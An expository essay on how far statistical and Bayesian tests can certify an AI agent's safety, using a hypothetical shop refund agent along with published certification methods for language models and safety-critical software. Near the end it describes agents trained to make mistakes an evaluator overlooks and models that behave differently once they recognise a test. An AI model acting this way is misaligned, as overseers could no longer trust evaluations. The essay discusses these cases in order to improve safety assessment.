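The psychologists Miller and Ulrich had argued that attaching 95% to a finished interval can be correct in another ordinary sense of "probability". In a second 2015 paper, *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues reply that the problem is the choice of group, or reference class, rather than the meaning of the word. A frequency is a share of some group, and every case belongs to many groups. To find the probability that a particular woman will die of cancer, one could count all women,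 everyone in her profession, or everyone in her town, and each count would give a different answer. The narrowest group contains only her and gives a probability of 0 or 1.

Confidence intervals have the same problem. In an example from Morey and colleagues, a sample of ten people gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for an average, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.21. A reliable source then reports that the true standard deviation is 0.15. Among samples that overestimate it by this much, 99.8% of intervals contain the true average. So the same interval belongs to one group in which 95% are correct and another in which 99.8% are. To show that the wording makes no difference, Morey and colleagues replace "confident" with the invented word "bunky" and find that the interval is both 95% and 99.8% bunky.

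The refund agent's certificate also belongs to several groups. Among all tests by this method, at least 95% of the bounds are correct. Among certificates alone, the share of correct bounds depends on how many good agents developers send in, and it may differ for certificates issued to this developer. Among clean tests of this one agent, the share is 0% or 100%. The test's statistics do not determine which group the manager should use.

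Even the stated confidence can vary while the claim and the data stay the same. After 300 clean episodes, a tester could support the claim that the harm rate is below 1% by any of these valid methods:

| Method | Highest confidence in "below 1%" |
|---|---|
| Binomial formula, with 300 episodes fixed in advance | 95% |
| The running score that lets a tester stop at any time | 78% |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 6% |

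Different rules can give confidence levels of 95%, 78% and 6% for the same claim on the same evidence, so a reader can't treat each level as a degree of belief. Egon Pearson saw no inconsistency in results like these, because each probability belongs to the use of a particular rule. He wrote that a single figure is needed only when people separate the probability from the rule and attach it to a particular interval.

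The binomial formula makes the fullest use of the data here, which is a good reason to choose it and set aside the 6% figure. The 78% figure remains, because a tester who would have kept going after a harmful episode was not running a test with a fixed length and cannot claim 95%. Two testers could then have identical records of 300 clean episodes but state different confidence levels, only because they would have acted differently if harm had occurred. That difference makes sense if the confidence level describes a procedure, but it would be odd if it described how sure to be about the agent.

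Neyman meant his error rates to apply across a long series of varied problems, from astronomy to highway traffic, each with its own permitted error. He complained in 1977 that people thought they applied only to someone who tests the same hypothesis over and over. Over the whole series, the share of true hypotheses that researchers wrongly reject will be close to the average of the permitted errors. A company that tests a chatbot one week and a forklift robot the next can therefore still rely on this guarantee. But the guarantee covers all the company's tests together, and the manager is asking about one agent.

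The word "belief" in the 2015 paper is therefore stronger than its method justifies. A manager could reasonably adopt a credence of 95% based on a certificate, but only with some reason from outside the test to treat this agent as typical of a group in which about 95% of such claims are true.

Arthur Bowley, another statistician, made a similar point when Neyman first presented confidence intervals in 1934. Morey and colleagues quote him as "not at all sure that the 'confidence' is not a 'confidence trick'". Bowley said the method establishes only that either the true value is within the limits or something improbable has happened. For the refund agent, either its harm rate is under 1% or it passed a test that agents with a rate of 1% or more pass less than 5% of the time. Bowley argued that weighing these possibilities against each other requires judging beforehand how likely the different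 values are, which is "the very thing that is supposed to be eliminated".

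## Safety as a degree of belief

Bayesian statisticians openly make the judgment that Bowley described. Before the test, they assign a credence to every possible harm rate, which is the prior. They then use the results to revise it into a posterior. The manager can now say that the refund agent is probably good, given the data, and mean it literally, but someone has to supply the prior. The words "our belief" in the 2015 paper would most naturally describe a posterior.

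A probability assigned to the harm rate describes uncertainty about the rate and does not make the rate itself random. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) separates "uncertainty-in-the-world", such as which customer will write next, from uncertainty in people's beliefs, such as what the harm rate is. Bayesians use probability for both. Engineers often call a posterior credence "confidence" too, but *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) warns that the Bayesian and frequentist notions of confidence have "radically different meanings".

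### Three priors for the refund agent

By Bayes' theorem, the posterior credence in each harm rate p is proportional to the prior credence in it, multiplied by the probability of the test record at that rate. For 300 clean episodes:

posterior(p) ∝ prior(p) × (1 − p)^300

Beta distributions are convenient priors for this calculation. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is roughly equivalent to having already seen *a* harmful episodes and *b* harmless ones, so observing 300 more harmless episodes changes it to Beta(*a*, *b* + 300).

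Suppose three people assess the refund agent. One uses the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), under which every harm rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Another uses Beta(0.5, 0.5), a standard choice known as the Jeffreys prior, which favors rates near 0 and 100%. The third has seen similar agents cause harm in about 3% of episodes and uses Beta(3, 97). Their credences that the harm rate is below 1% are:

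| Prior | Before the test | After 300 clean episodes | After 299 clean and 1 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 95.1% | 80% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 6% | 98.6% | 89% |
| Beta(3, 97) | 8% | 76% | 57% |

The third assessor starts with the highest credence that the agent is good and ends with the lowest. The uniform prior looks more pessimistic than Beta(3, 97) because it gives even odds that the agent causes harm in more than half of its conversations. But a few clean episodes rule out rates that high, and most of the credence moves to very low rates. Beta(3, 97) concentrates on rates of a few percent, which take more clean episodes to rule out. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, make the general point that a pessimistic prior can lead to an optimistic conclusion.

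The last column shows another difference from the certificate. One harmful episode in 300 makes the agent fail the test, yet all three assessors are much more confident in it than before. An agent with a harm rate of 1% would cause an average of three harmful episodes in 300, so seeing only one is mild evidence of a lower rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that for this reason a single harmful output can favor the safer of two hypotheses.

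A posterior can also describe more than a model's average safety. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates how reliably a language model handles each prompt in a benchmark. For JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the paper reports a 90% probability that the model handles at least one prompt safely less than 2% of the time. An attacker who found such a prompt would almost always succeed, however safe the model was on average.

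### Why the uniform prior gives almost 95%

The uniform prior gives a credence of 1 − 0.99^301, and the frequentist confidence level is 1 − 0.99^300, so the two differ by one episode. Zhao and colleagues found the same for self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, both methods require about 275 million miles without a death, and their answers differ by one mile.

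The match also holds when the test includes harmful episodes, but only with this prior and for upper bounds from a test of fixed length. The table shows how far other priors depart from it. Changing the stopping rule also breaks the match. The running score gave only 78% confidence for the same record, but the uniform posterior is 95.1% in either case because, at any given harm rate, the tester's plans for what to do next don't change the probability of the record. Not depending on those plans is an advantage for a manager who wants to know about this agent.

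The near match makes it easy to report a frequentist result as a credence without noticing that the credence requires a prior. Bishop and colleagues write that 4,602 clean tests give 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and add that the probability of a higher failure rate is 1%. The second claim is correct for a uniform prior, but they do not mention one.

### Whose credence a certificate reports

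Thomas and colleagues did not say whose belief they meant by "our belief". For the refund agent, it could be the belief of the developer, the assessor, or anyone who reasons well from the test results.

On the subjective view, a credence belongs to a particular person, so a certificate reports the credence of whoever signs it. Bishop and colleagues take this view of expert judgment in discussing the early-1990s licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Experts could not agree that the software in its main protection system would fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and regulators eventually accepted a figure of 1 in 1,000. Bishop and colleagues complain that nobody could say how confident the assessor was in either figure, or how confident the regulator needed to be. They want assessors to express such confidence as subjective probabilities.

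The manager has no obvious reason to adopt someone else's credence. A developer could use Beta(0.5, 0.5) and report 98.6%, while a skeptical assessor used Beta(3, 97) and reported 76%, and neither would have made a mathematical error. The developer also benefits from the higher figure. Expertise alone does not settle the matter. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert on critical software sees few products and rarely learns the true failure rate of a reliable one.

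On the evidential view, the figure in a certificate measures how strongly the evidence supports the claim, which is the credence someone should have if they knew that evidence and nothing else. This view fits the phrase "given the observed data" better, and it would give the manager a reason to adopt the figure. But it requires the evidence to single out one prior, and it is hard to see how 300 test episodes could do that.

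The uniform prior is neutral only about the harm rate per conversation. Suppose the agent has 100 conversations a day, and a second assessor instead puts a uniform prior on the fraction of days with at least one wrongful refund. That is equivalent to a Beta(1, 100) prior on the harm rate per conversation, and after the clean test it gives a credence of 98.2% instead of 95.1%, even though both assessors claim to have started from ignorance. The Jeffreys prior avoids this problem, because its rule gives equivalent answers for the daily and the per-conversation rate. But it also gives even odds, before the test, that the agent causes harm in more than half of its conversations, which hardly anyone would believe of an agent that a developer had submitted for assessment.

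Kaur separates the prior odds, which people may dispute, from the factor by which the test changes them, which people can share. Multiplying the two gives the odds that the agent is good after the test. If the only possible harm rates are 0.5% and 1%, a clean test multiplies the prior odds by about 4.5, the likelihood ratio from Fisher's approach. A manager who started at even odds should end with a credence of 82% that the agent is good, and one who started at nine to one against should end at 33%. If the manager knows how often candidate agents turn out to be bad, that base rate can supply the prior odds.

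How much evidence is enough then depends on how bad the manager thinks each mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts at even odds and thinks deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator would need 915 clean trials to choose between rates of 0.5% and 1%.

Reporting the factor still requires judgment, because someone has to choose which harm rates to compare. If the alternative to 1% is 0.1%, the same clean test multiplies the odds by about 15. But the manager can check the calculation without sharing the developer's opinion of the agent. The subjective view seems right about what a posterior is, but a posterior is of little use to someone who doesn't know the prior.

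### Conservative Bayesian inference

Even an honest assessor may be unable to state a full prior. Beta(3, 97) assigns an exact credence to every range of harm rates, even 0.31% to 0.32%, and nobody has evidence that precise. Zhao and colleagues warn that choosing a convenient curve adds assumptions the assessor cannot justify. The choice of curve might not matter much with many varied results, but after a test with no failures the conclusion depends heavily on the prior.

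Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference, which requires the assessor to state only the beliefs they can defend, not a complete prior. Many complete priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method finds the one that leads to the worst conclusion after the test.

Suppose that before the test, the refund assessor will say only that they are 50% confident the harm rate is at most 0.1%. They might base this on the developer's record with similar agents.

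1. Half of the credence belongs somewhere between 0 and 0.1%. The worst place for it is exactly 0.1%, where a good agent is least likely to produce a clean record.
2. The other half belongs somewhere above 0.1%. The worst place for it is exactly 1%, where the agent is bad but has the best chance of passing.
3. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior for this two-point prior.

With θ as the stated credence, the lowest credence that the harm rate is below 1% after n clean episodes is

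θ(0.999)^n / [θ(0.999)^n + (1 − θ)(0.99)^n]

For θ = 50% and n = 300, this is 93.8%. It would be 63% if the assessor had started with only 10% confidence, and 99.3% with 90%. The result is a floor, even though nobody believes, as the two-point prior assumes, that the harm rate must be either 0.1% or 1%. People with different complete priors can all accept that their credence should be at least 93.8%, provided they accept the assessor's one statement. The holder of Beta(3, 97) would not accept that statement, because that prior gives almost no credence to rates as low as 0.1%.

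The method can require less testing than a frequentist one. In Zhao and colleagues' example, an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. The assessor then needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of the frequentist 275 million, to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. With an initial confidence of 10%, the requirement rises to 476 million. A developer therefore has a strong incentive to overstate the initial confidence, and nothing in the mathematics prevents this.

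The worst prior also depends on the question. If the manager wants to know the probability of harm in the next conversation, the worst prior puts the second half of the credence on a harm rate of about 0.52%. A higher rate would mean more harm, but a clean test would make that rate less credible. The highest probability of harm is then about 0.19%. But 0.52% is below the shop's limit, so anyone who reused this prior to judge whether the agent is good would get a credence of 100%, when the true floor is 93.8%. Zhao and colleagues warn that errors of this kind always make the system look better than it should.

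Bishop and colleagues developed the method to examine an argument they had encountered about Sizewell B. People were fairly confident that the software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and concluded that they could safely treat the weaker figure of 1 in 1,000 as true. Without test results, that conclusion requires 99.91% confidence in the stronger figure, because if that figure is wrong, the system might fail every time. Tests soon rule out such a system. Before testing, an expert who is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.05% must allow for a failure probability of about 1.05% on the next demand. After 50 clean tests, that probability falls to 0.057%.

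### Systems that may have no faults

The refund assessor's single statement gives no reason to think that the harm rate is below 0.1%. The lowest credence that the rate is below 0.05% therefore stays at zero, however many clean episodes follow.

An assessor who gives some credence to the system having no faults at all can avoid this limit. A language model is unlikely to be faultless, but the shop might add a small program that blocks every refund outside its rules, and careful checking might make it plausible that this program is correct. As Strigini and Povyakalo explain, a program without faults will never fail, so 90% credence that it has none implies at least a 90% probability that it will work for as long as anyone uses it. To get 90% assurance for 10,000 uses from a failure rate alone, the assessor would have to show a rate of about 1 failure in 100,000 uses.

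Test results can raise the figure further. Suppose the assessor has 50% credence that the blocking program has no faults, and it then handles 300 test cases correctly. The test would probably have exposed a fault that caused frequent failures, and a fault that caused very rare failures would probably not matter in the next 300 cases. The worst case is an intermediate failure rate of about 0.29%, which gives an 83% probability that the program will handle the next 300 cases correctly. If the assessor had started with 90% credence, the worst-case probability would be 97%. For much longer periods, the guaranteed probability falls back toward the initial credence.

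Evidence for the initial credence is hard to find. A developer may point to earlier programs that ran for years without failing, but Strigini and Povyakalo admit that this does not prove those programs had no faults. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes experiments to test the theory that derives predictions of failure-free operation from confidence that software has no faults.

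### When the test includes failures

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, November 2025) gives a more general solution. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into any number of ranges and states a credence for each. The paper's theorem then gives the lowest probability, consistent with those credences, that the next m uses will all succeed after any number of successes and failures.

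A manager often wants to know how confident to be that an agent is safe. Under the uniform prior, 300 episodes without harm give a 95% credence that the refund agent's harm rate is below 1%, but only a 75% credence that the next 100 conversations will include no wrongful refund.

Salako and Muhammad measured how much such predictions depend on having a complete prior. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean tests are enough for a 99% probability that the next 46 uses will go well. They then kept only three facts about that prior: the probability it assigns to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior that fits those facts requires 46,861 clean tests. If one test fails, the requirements rise to 9,229 tests for the uniform prior and 52,320 for the worst one. Most of the original result's apparent strength therefore came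 from the exact shape of the uniform prior, which few assessors could defend.

A single failure can also permanently reduce the guaranteed probability to zero. The refund assessor's statement allows all of the favorable 50% to be placed on a harm rate of zero. One wrongful refund would rule out a rate of zero and leave only rates above 0.1%, which could be as high as the remaining evidence allowed. To avoid this, the assessor must also have grounds to think that the rate is not almost zero.

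Salako and Muhammad answer the charge that the method is too cautious by saying that it can be only as pessimistic as the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but a worst case can still be much more pessimistic than anything the assessor believes. As the assessor states credences for more and narrower ranges, the result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one.

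### When test episodes may be correlated

The calculations so far assume independent episodes. Kaur notes that test prompts often come from a few templates, which makes a clean record more likely at any given harm rate. If the refund test used groups of ten similar conversations, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, its 300 episodes would provide roughly as much evidence as 158 independent ones. This correction requires an estimate of the correlation, but an assessor may not know whether the episodes are correlated at all.

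*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes that doubt in the prior. Its model has two unknowns: the failure rate, and the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. The tests are independent if these are equal, and failures cluster if the second is higher. In the extreme case, either every test fails or none does. This could happen to the refund agent if all its wrongful refunds came from one faulty setting that stayed the same throughout an evaluation. If the setting was wrong in 1% of evaluations, the agent would have a 99% chance of a clean record, whether the evaluation had 300 episodes or 300,000.

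Suppose the refund assessor still has 50% credence that the harm rate is at most 0.1%, but now has 5% credence that the episodes are positively correlated. In the worst case, that 5% all falls on a bad agent whose episodes are either all harmful or all harmless. The lowest credence that the agent is good then changes as follows.

| Clean episodes | If certainly independent | With 5% credence in correlation |
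|---|---|---|
| 300 | 93.8% | 84% |
| 450 | 98.3% | 85% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 79% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 33% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 6% |

At first, clean episodes raise confidence in the agent because they rule out a bad agent with independent failures. After about 450, further clean episodes lower it. Even a very good agent, with a harm rate of 0.1%, should cause about five harmful episodes in 5,000, so a perfect record is more likely if the test could not have shown any harm. Salako and Zhao found the same rise and fall for three assessors of a nuclear protection system, each with a different Beta prior and a 5% credence in positive correlation.

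The credence in the refund example falls so fast mostly because of the worst-case assumption that a good agent has a harm rate of exactly 0.1%. If the assessor spread the favorable 50% evenly between 0 and 0.1%, the credence after 5,000 clean episodes would be 67%. It would still eventually fall toward zero, because even a very low harm rate produces some harm in a long enough test.

This changes if the assessor gives some credence to the system having no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that the lowest credence then keeps rising with each clean test, though not to certainty. If the refund assessor's 50% were credence in a harm rate of exactly zero, the lowest credence would approach 91%. More testing could not raise it above that, because a test that never shows harm would give any agent the same record as a perfect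 one.

A record with failures can therefore support more confidence than a perfect one. If one of 3,000 episodes is harmful, the assessor knows that the episodes are not all alike and that the test can detect harm. Suppose the assessor considers only the three possibilities on which the table is based: a good agent with a rate of 0.1%, a bad one with independent failures, and a bad one whose episodes are all alike. The assessor's credence that the agent is good is then almost 100% after one harmful episode in 3,000, compared with 33% after none.

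Salako and Zhao's full analysis is more cautious, because it allows for weaker correlations that one failure does not rule out. Confidence can still approach certainty, but this may take a very large number of further successes, and each additional failure adds considerably to that number. If the assessor's initial credence in positive correlation is at least as high as their credence in a very low failure rate, a few isolated failures leave the floor on confidence at zero, no matter how long testing continues.

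The model is too simple for its exact figures to deserve much weight, since it links each result only to the one before and keeps the strength of that link fixed. The underlying problem does not depend on those details. A long clean record may mean that the agent is good, that the test cases were too easy, or that the software checking the results missed the failures, and running more episodes of the same kind will not show which explanation is right.

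An assessor can investigate them without waiting for the agent to fail. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same test on a model known to produce the harm. For the refund test, the assessor could test an agent that pays wrongful refunds in a known share of conversations and count how many of those refunds the test records.

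## When test data differ from deployment

Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment does not stay the same, an assumption called stationarity. They do not say how approximate, and this cannot be inferred from the confidence level, because the permitted error of 5% covers only an unlucky draw of episodes from the tested environment.

A Bayesian assessor has the same problem, because the posterior describes the refund agent's harm rate in conversations like those in the test, which may not resemble next year's. According to Kaur, a safety evaluation needs enough episodes, test inputs that represent real use, and good behavior that extends beyond the cases in the test. Of these, only the number of episodes affects the 95% figure.

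Suppose the refund agent pays wrongful refunds to 0.3% of ordinary customers and to 5% of customers who are practised at talking staff into refunds. If practised customers make up 2% of the test, the harm rate in the test is about 0.4%, so the agent is good. People then hear that the agent is easy to persuade, and the share of practised customers rises to 20%. The harm rate is now 1.24%, but the confidence level on the certificate is still 95%.

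The shop can protect itself against this particular change by testing the agent separately with each kind of customer. If the agent completes 299 clean episodes with each kind, the tester can certify it for any mix of the two. A mix can only reach a harm rate of 1% if the rate is at least 1% with one of the kinds, and the agent would then pass that kind's test less than 5% of the time. Prinster and colleagues mention a 2022 extension of Seldonian algorithms that also keeps the guarantee valid when the makeup of the population changes between training and deployment.

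*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) applies the same idea to machine-learning components such as the object detector in a car. It divides the conditions of use into situations, such as a rainy, windy night, keeps a separate Bayesian estimate of reliability for each, and weights the estimates by how often each situation is likely to occur. Applied to a detector trained on driving images, the method exposed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden. However, dividing the data leaves less evidence for each situation. Three conditions with two values each give eight situations, and 300 clean episodes spread evenly over them would put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in each at nearly 8%. The method also assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, so it still needs stationarity on a smaller scale.

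Dividing the data helps only with situations someone thought to include. If 1% of real conversations are of a kind the test left out, no number of clean episodes can show that the overall harm rate is below 1%, because the agent might do harm in all of those conversations. If the untested share is at most 0.5%, the tester needs 595 clean episodes instead of 299. That 0.5% is a judgment about the shop's future customers, and the test does not measure it.

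### Certificates for language models

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) issue certificates of this kind for language models. They bound the probability that a model gives at least one catastrophic response, such as usable instructions for a cyberattack, in a conversation of several turns. They start from 68 harmful topics, 40 in cybercrime and 28 in chemistry and biology. Each topic has a pool of 100 related questions and four rules for drawing a sequence from it. For each topic and rule, they sample 50 sequences, have GPT-4o judge the responses, and calculate a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval. This interval uses the same exact binomial method as the refund certificate, but splits the permitted error between a lower and an upper limit.

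They tested six models available in 2025. For each model, the table gives the median limits across the cybercrime topics under the rules that produced the lowest and highest risk.

| Model | Lowest-risk rule | Highest-risk rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 32–61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26–55% | 43–72% |
| Mistral Large | 40–69% | 65–89% |
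| DeepSeek-R1 | 47–75% | 72–94% |

The probability depends heavily on the rule for choosing questions. The rule that produced DeepSeek-R1's highest risk produced Claude Sonnet 4's lowest, so a ranking of models by their "worst" conversations would depend on which rule the tester used. Wang and colleagues say that their rules capture strategies an attacker might naturally use. That is plausible, but the questions came from three language models, not from real conversations. Two of those models, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large, were also among the models tested.

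Fifty sequences are enough to show that a model is dangerous under a given rule, but not that it is safe. Even with no harmful responses in fifty sequences, the upper limit on the rate of such responses is 7.1%, which is far too high for a response that could help someone build a weapon. The study also contains 1,632 intervals, one for each combination of topic, rule and model. At 95% confidence, about 80 of them could be wrong by chance alone. These errors matter little for the medians, but a good deal to someone who picks out one topic.

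The results do support the case for testing whole conversations. Wang and colleagues also put each question to the models separately. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower limit on the failure rate in conversations exceeded the failure rate on single questions by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 cases. A certificate based on single questions, though valid for those questions, would have badly understated the risk in conversations.

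*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. This approach avoids the problem of choosing representative prompts, but each bound covers only one prompt.

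In four experiments, two small models received harmful requests at various settings and generated about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at each. None of the sampled answers were harmful. The 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals all started at zero, with upper limits from 3.8% to 28%. By the binomial formula, those limits correspond to between about 11 and 95 sampled answers, so they mostly reflect how little text the models produced. Results also depend on settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. In a separate example, a prompt produced no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0. Changing the temperature changes the policy, so certifying a model at one temperature does not certify it at another.

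In three of the experiments, an answer counts as harmful if it contains any of three listed terms. For a request about breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, the terms are names of software tools. An answer that warns that hacking is illegal and then names a common networking package on the list counts as harmful, while a detailed answer that avoids the listed names does not. The intervals are valid for the presence of those words, but no number of samples would establish whether the words are a good measure of harm.

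### Bounds proved from the model's own probabilities

Nazeri and colleagues also calculate a lower bound on the probability of harm, without sampling error. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The true probability of harm must be at least the sum of the probabilities of the different harmful answers found. The researchers found lower bounds of up to about 1.3 in a million at settings where sampling had produced no harmful answers.

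These bounds have no confidence level, because nothing in the calculation depends on chance. Given the definition of harm, they are claims about the model itself. They are also very weak, since a lower bound of one in a million is compatible with a harm rate under 1%. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from the harmful answers they found that one model "cannot be certified for safety", but this is true only if safety means that harm is impossible.

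An upper bound is harder to prove, because it has to cover answers that nobody has found. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this for off-topic answers by adding a second model. The main model, L, is a capable language model. The guide, G, is a much smaller one that has been trained only on text about the permitted topic. The combined system, M, works like this:

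1. L proposes an answer y to the prompt x.
2. The system compares L(y|x), the probability that L gave to the answer, with G(y), the probability that G gives to the same text without seeing the prompt.
3. If L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), the system returns the answer. N is the number of tokens in the answer, and the developer chooses k.
4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

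On any one try, the system can return y only if L's probability for it was at most 2^(kN)·G(y). With T tries, therefore,

M(y|x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt, including any an attacker designs. For a 20-token answer with k = 5 and one try, the bound is roughly 10^−30 if the answer is off-topic and G gives each token a probability of about one in a thousand. If the answer is on-topic and G gives each token a probability of one in eight, the bound is far above 1 and therefore restricts nothing.

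Emde and colleagues tried this on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. When they set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of good answers, at least 95% of the off-topic texts in each test set had a bound below 10^−10. Tighter limits made the system reject more good answers. The unrestricted model scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. The score fell to 66.7% when every off-topic text in the test set had to have a bound of at most 10^−5, and to 47.7% when the limit was 10^−10.

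For any particular answer, the bound is a claim about the policy itself, if "the policy" means the combined system. Two assessors who calculate the bound will get the same number, and later test results cannot change it. In one way it is more a fact about the policy than "good" is, because it does not depend on the environment. The refund agent became bad when a second shop with different customers installed it, but a bound that holds for every prompt would hold in both shops.

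Concluding from this bound that "the system stays on topic" still rests on belief. Nobody can list every forbidden answer, so Emde and colleagues check a finite set of examples and treat the worst of them as an approximation to the worst of all. This inference from a sample comes without a confidence level. The bound also applies to each answer separately. Emde and colleagues describe a system that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one response from a forbidden set per year, and they recommend a limit of about 10^−9. At 315 million requests a year, that limit would allow any particular forbidden response about once every three years, so a set of 1,000 such responses could produce a total of about 315 a year.

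The proof assumes that the software follows the four steps, calculates both probabilities correctly, and runs the same two models that the developer certified. People can check all of this by inspecting and testing the software, not by reading the theorem.

The greatest gap is between being on-topic and being harmless. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot, for which "Once a year" is a normal answer. If a user asks how often to shower, the system might accept the same answer, because the guide scores the answer without the question. They add that the guide may be unable to tell a sentence from its opposite. The certificate would be almost useless for the refund agent, because a guide trained on customer service would assign a high probability to "I have refunded your order."

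### Learned evaluators as proxies

Many tests use a proxy for what they are meant to measure, such as a language model that judges whether an answer was harmful. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI*, a 2026 analysis of methods that train AI systems under probabilistic safety constraints, identifies this as a critical weakness. According to the paper, proxies such as learned evaluators and inferred feedback can introduce dependencies that break the assumptions behind a certificate. A system may then appear certified while it violates its constraint.

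Suppose that in the refund test, another language model reads each transcript and flags wrongful refunds. If it misses 60% of them at random, an agent with a true harm rate of 2% will have a flagged rate of only 0.8%. Its chance of a clean record over 300 episodes then rises from about 0.2% to 9%, which exceeds the permitted error of 5%. A tester who knows the miss rate can correct for this. To show that the true rate is below 1%, the tester must show that the flagged rate is below 0.4%, which takes 748 clean episodes.

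Dependence between the evaluator's errors is worse because a longer test does not help, as with correlated episodes. If one in ten evaluators built this way cannot detect any wrongful refunds, and the same evaluator grades every episode, a bad agent will pass at least 10% of tests, however long they are.

Training can also teach the agent to make the kinds of mistakes that the evaluator overlooks, if the developer rewards the agent whenever the evaluator approves. A miss rate measured on another agent's refunds would then be too low for this one. The method of Chittepu and colleagues is open to this problem because the same cost model guides the training and scores the final safety test, even though the two use separate prompts.

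*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* derives conditions under which a valid certificate is still possible. *ProxyGuard* (2026) extends the rule about separate safety data to proxies. The audit sample must not be used to build the proxy, fit the model, or choose the thresholds or requirements. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) covers searches in which predictions stand in for costly experiments. Predictions can guide what to try next, and the guarantee holds however bad they are, as long as only real measurements count toward the conclusion. If predictions count as measurements, certification can fail. A middle option is to calibrate the predictions against real measurements and widen the bounds accordingly.

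For the shop, the language model can therefore look for suspicious transcripts during development, but the 300 episodes that count as evidence should be checked against payment records and refund rules. This check is more expensive, and it may be impossible where harm leaves no such record.

### What operational records leave out

Data from real use come from the environment that matters, but they are often less detailed than test data. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none. A coarse log records only that a failure occurred, while a detailed log records which kind.

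They use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor draws the worst conclusion consistent with their stated beliefs. The assessor starts with 90% credence that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and needs 95% confidence in a weaker limit on the failure rate before accepting it. If there are no failures, the assessor needs the same amount of evidence whether the logs are coarse or detailed.

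Calculations from a detailed log and a coarse log give different results after a single failure. Suppose the failure comes after about 900 billion decisions without one, and the assessor believes that neither kind of failure can be rarer than one in 10^15. With the detailed log, the monitor then needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. With the coarse log, the calculated number is about a thousandth of that. Both calculations are conservative by the method's own standard, but the one that uses less information gives the more optimistic answer.

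The difference is even greater if the assessor can set a minimum only for the two kinds of failure combined, because every good monitor might then make only one kind of mistake. In the worst case, good monitors sometimes miss dangers but never raise false alarms, so a single false alarm proves that this monitor is bad, and no later record can restore confidence. An assessor with a coarse log would never notice the problem, because the calculation does not distinguish between the two kinds of failure.

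Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor who does not know what kinds of failure occurred should repeat the calculation for every possibility and keep the lowest answer. Two unclassified failures, for example, could be two missed dangers, two false alarms, or one of each. This method makes the result conservative again, though possibly too conservative to be useful.

Even a detailed log contains judgments. If the monitor makes the car brake and no accident follows, the braking may not have been necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually by simulation, and the simulation may be wrong. Results from road data also depend on stationarity, so they apply only until the next major software update or change in the driving environment.

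### Models that recognize tests

A test can also fail to represent real use because the model notices that it is a test. The same policy can produce different behavior in tests and in real use if tests contain some sign that real use lacks. This could not happen if the model were unable to find any difference between the two. Suppose a refund agent causes harm in 0.1% of test conversations and 5% of real ones. It has a 74% chance of completing 300 test conversations without harm, and running 3,000 would only estimate the 0.1% rate more precisely.

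Test results can overstate or understate how safe a model will be in deployment. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because someone is testing it, or badly because it detects that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

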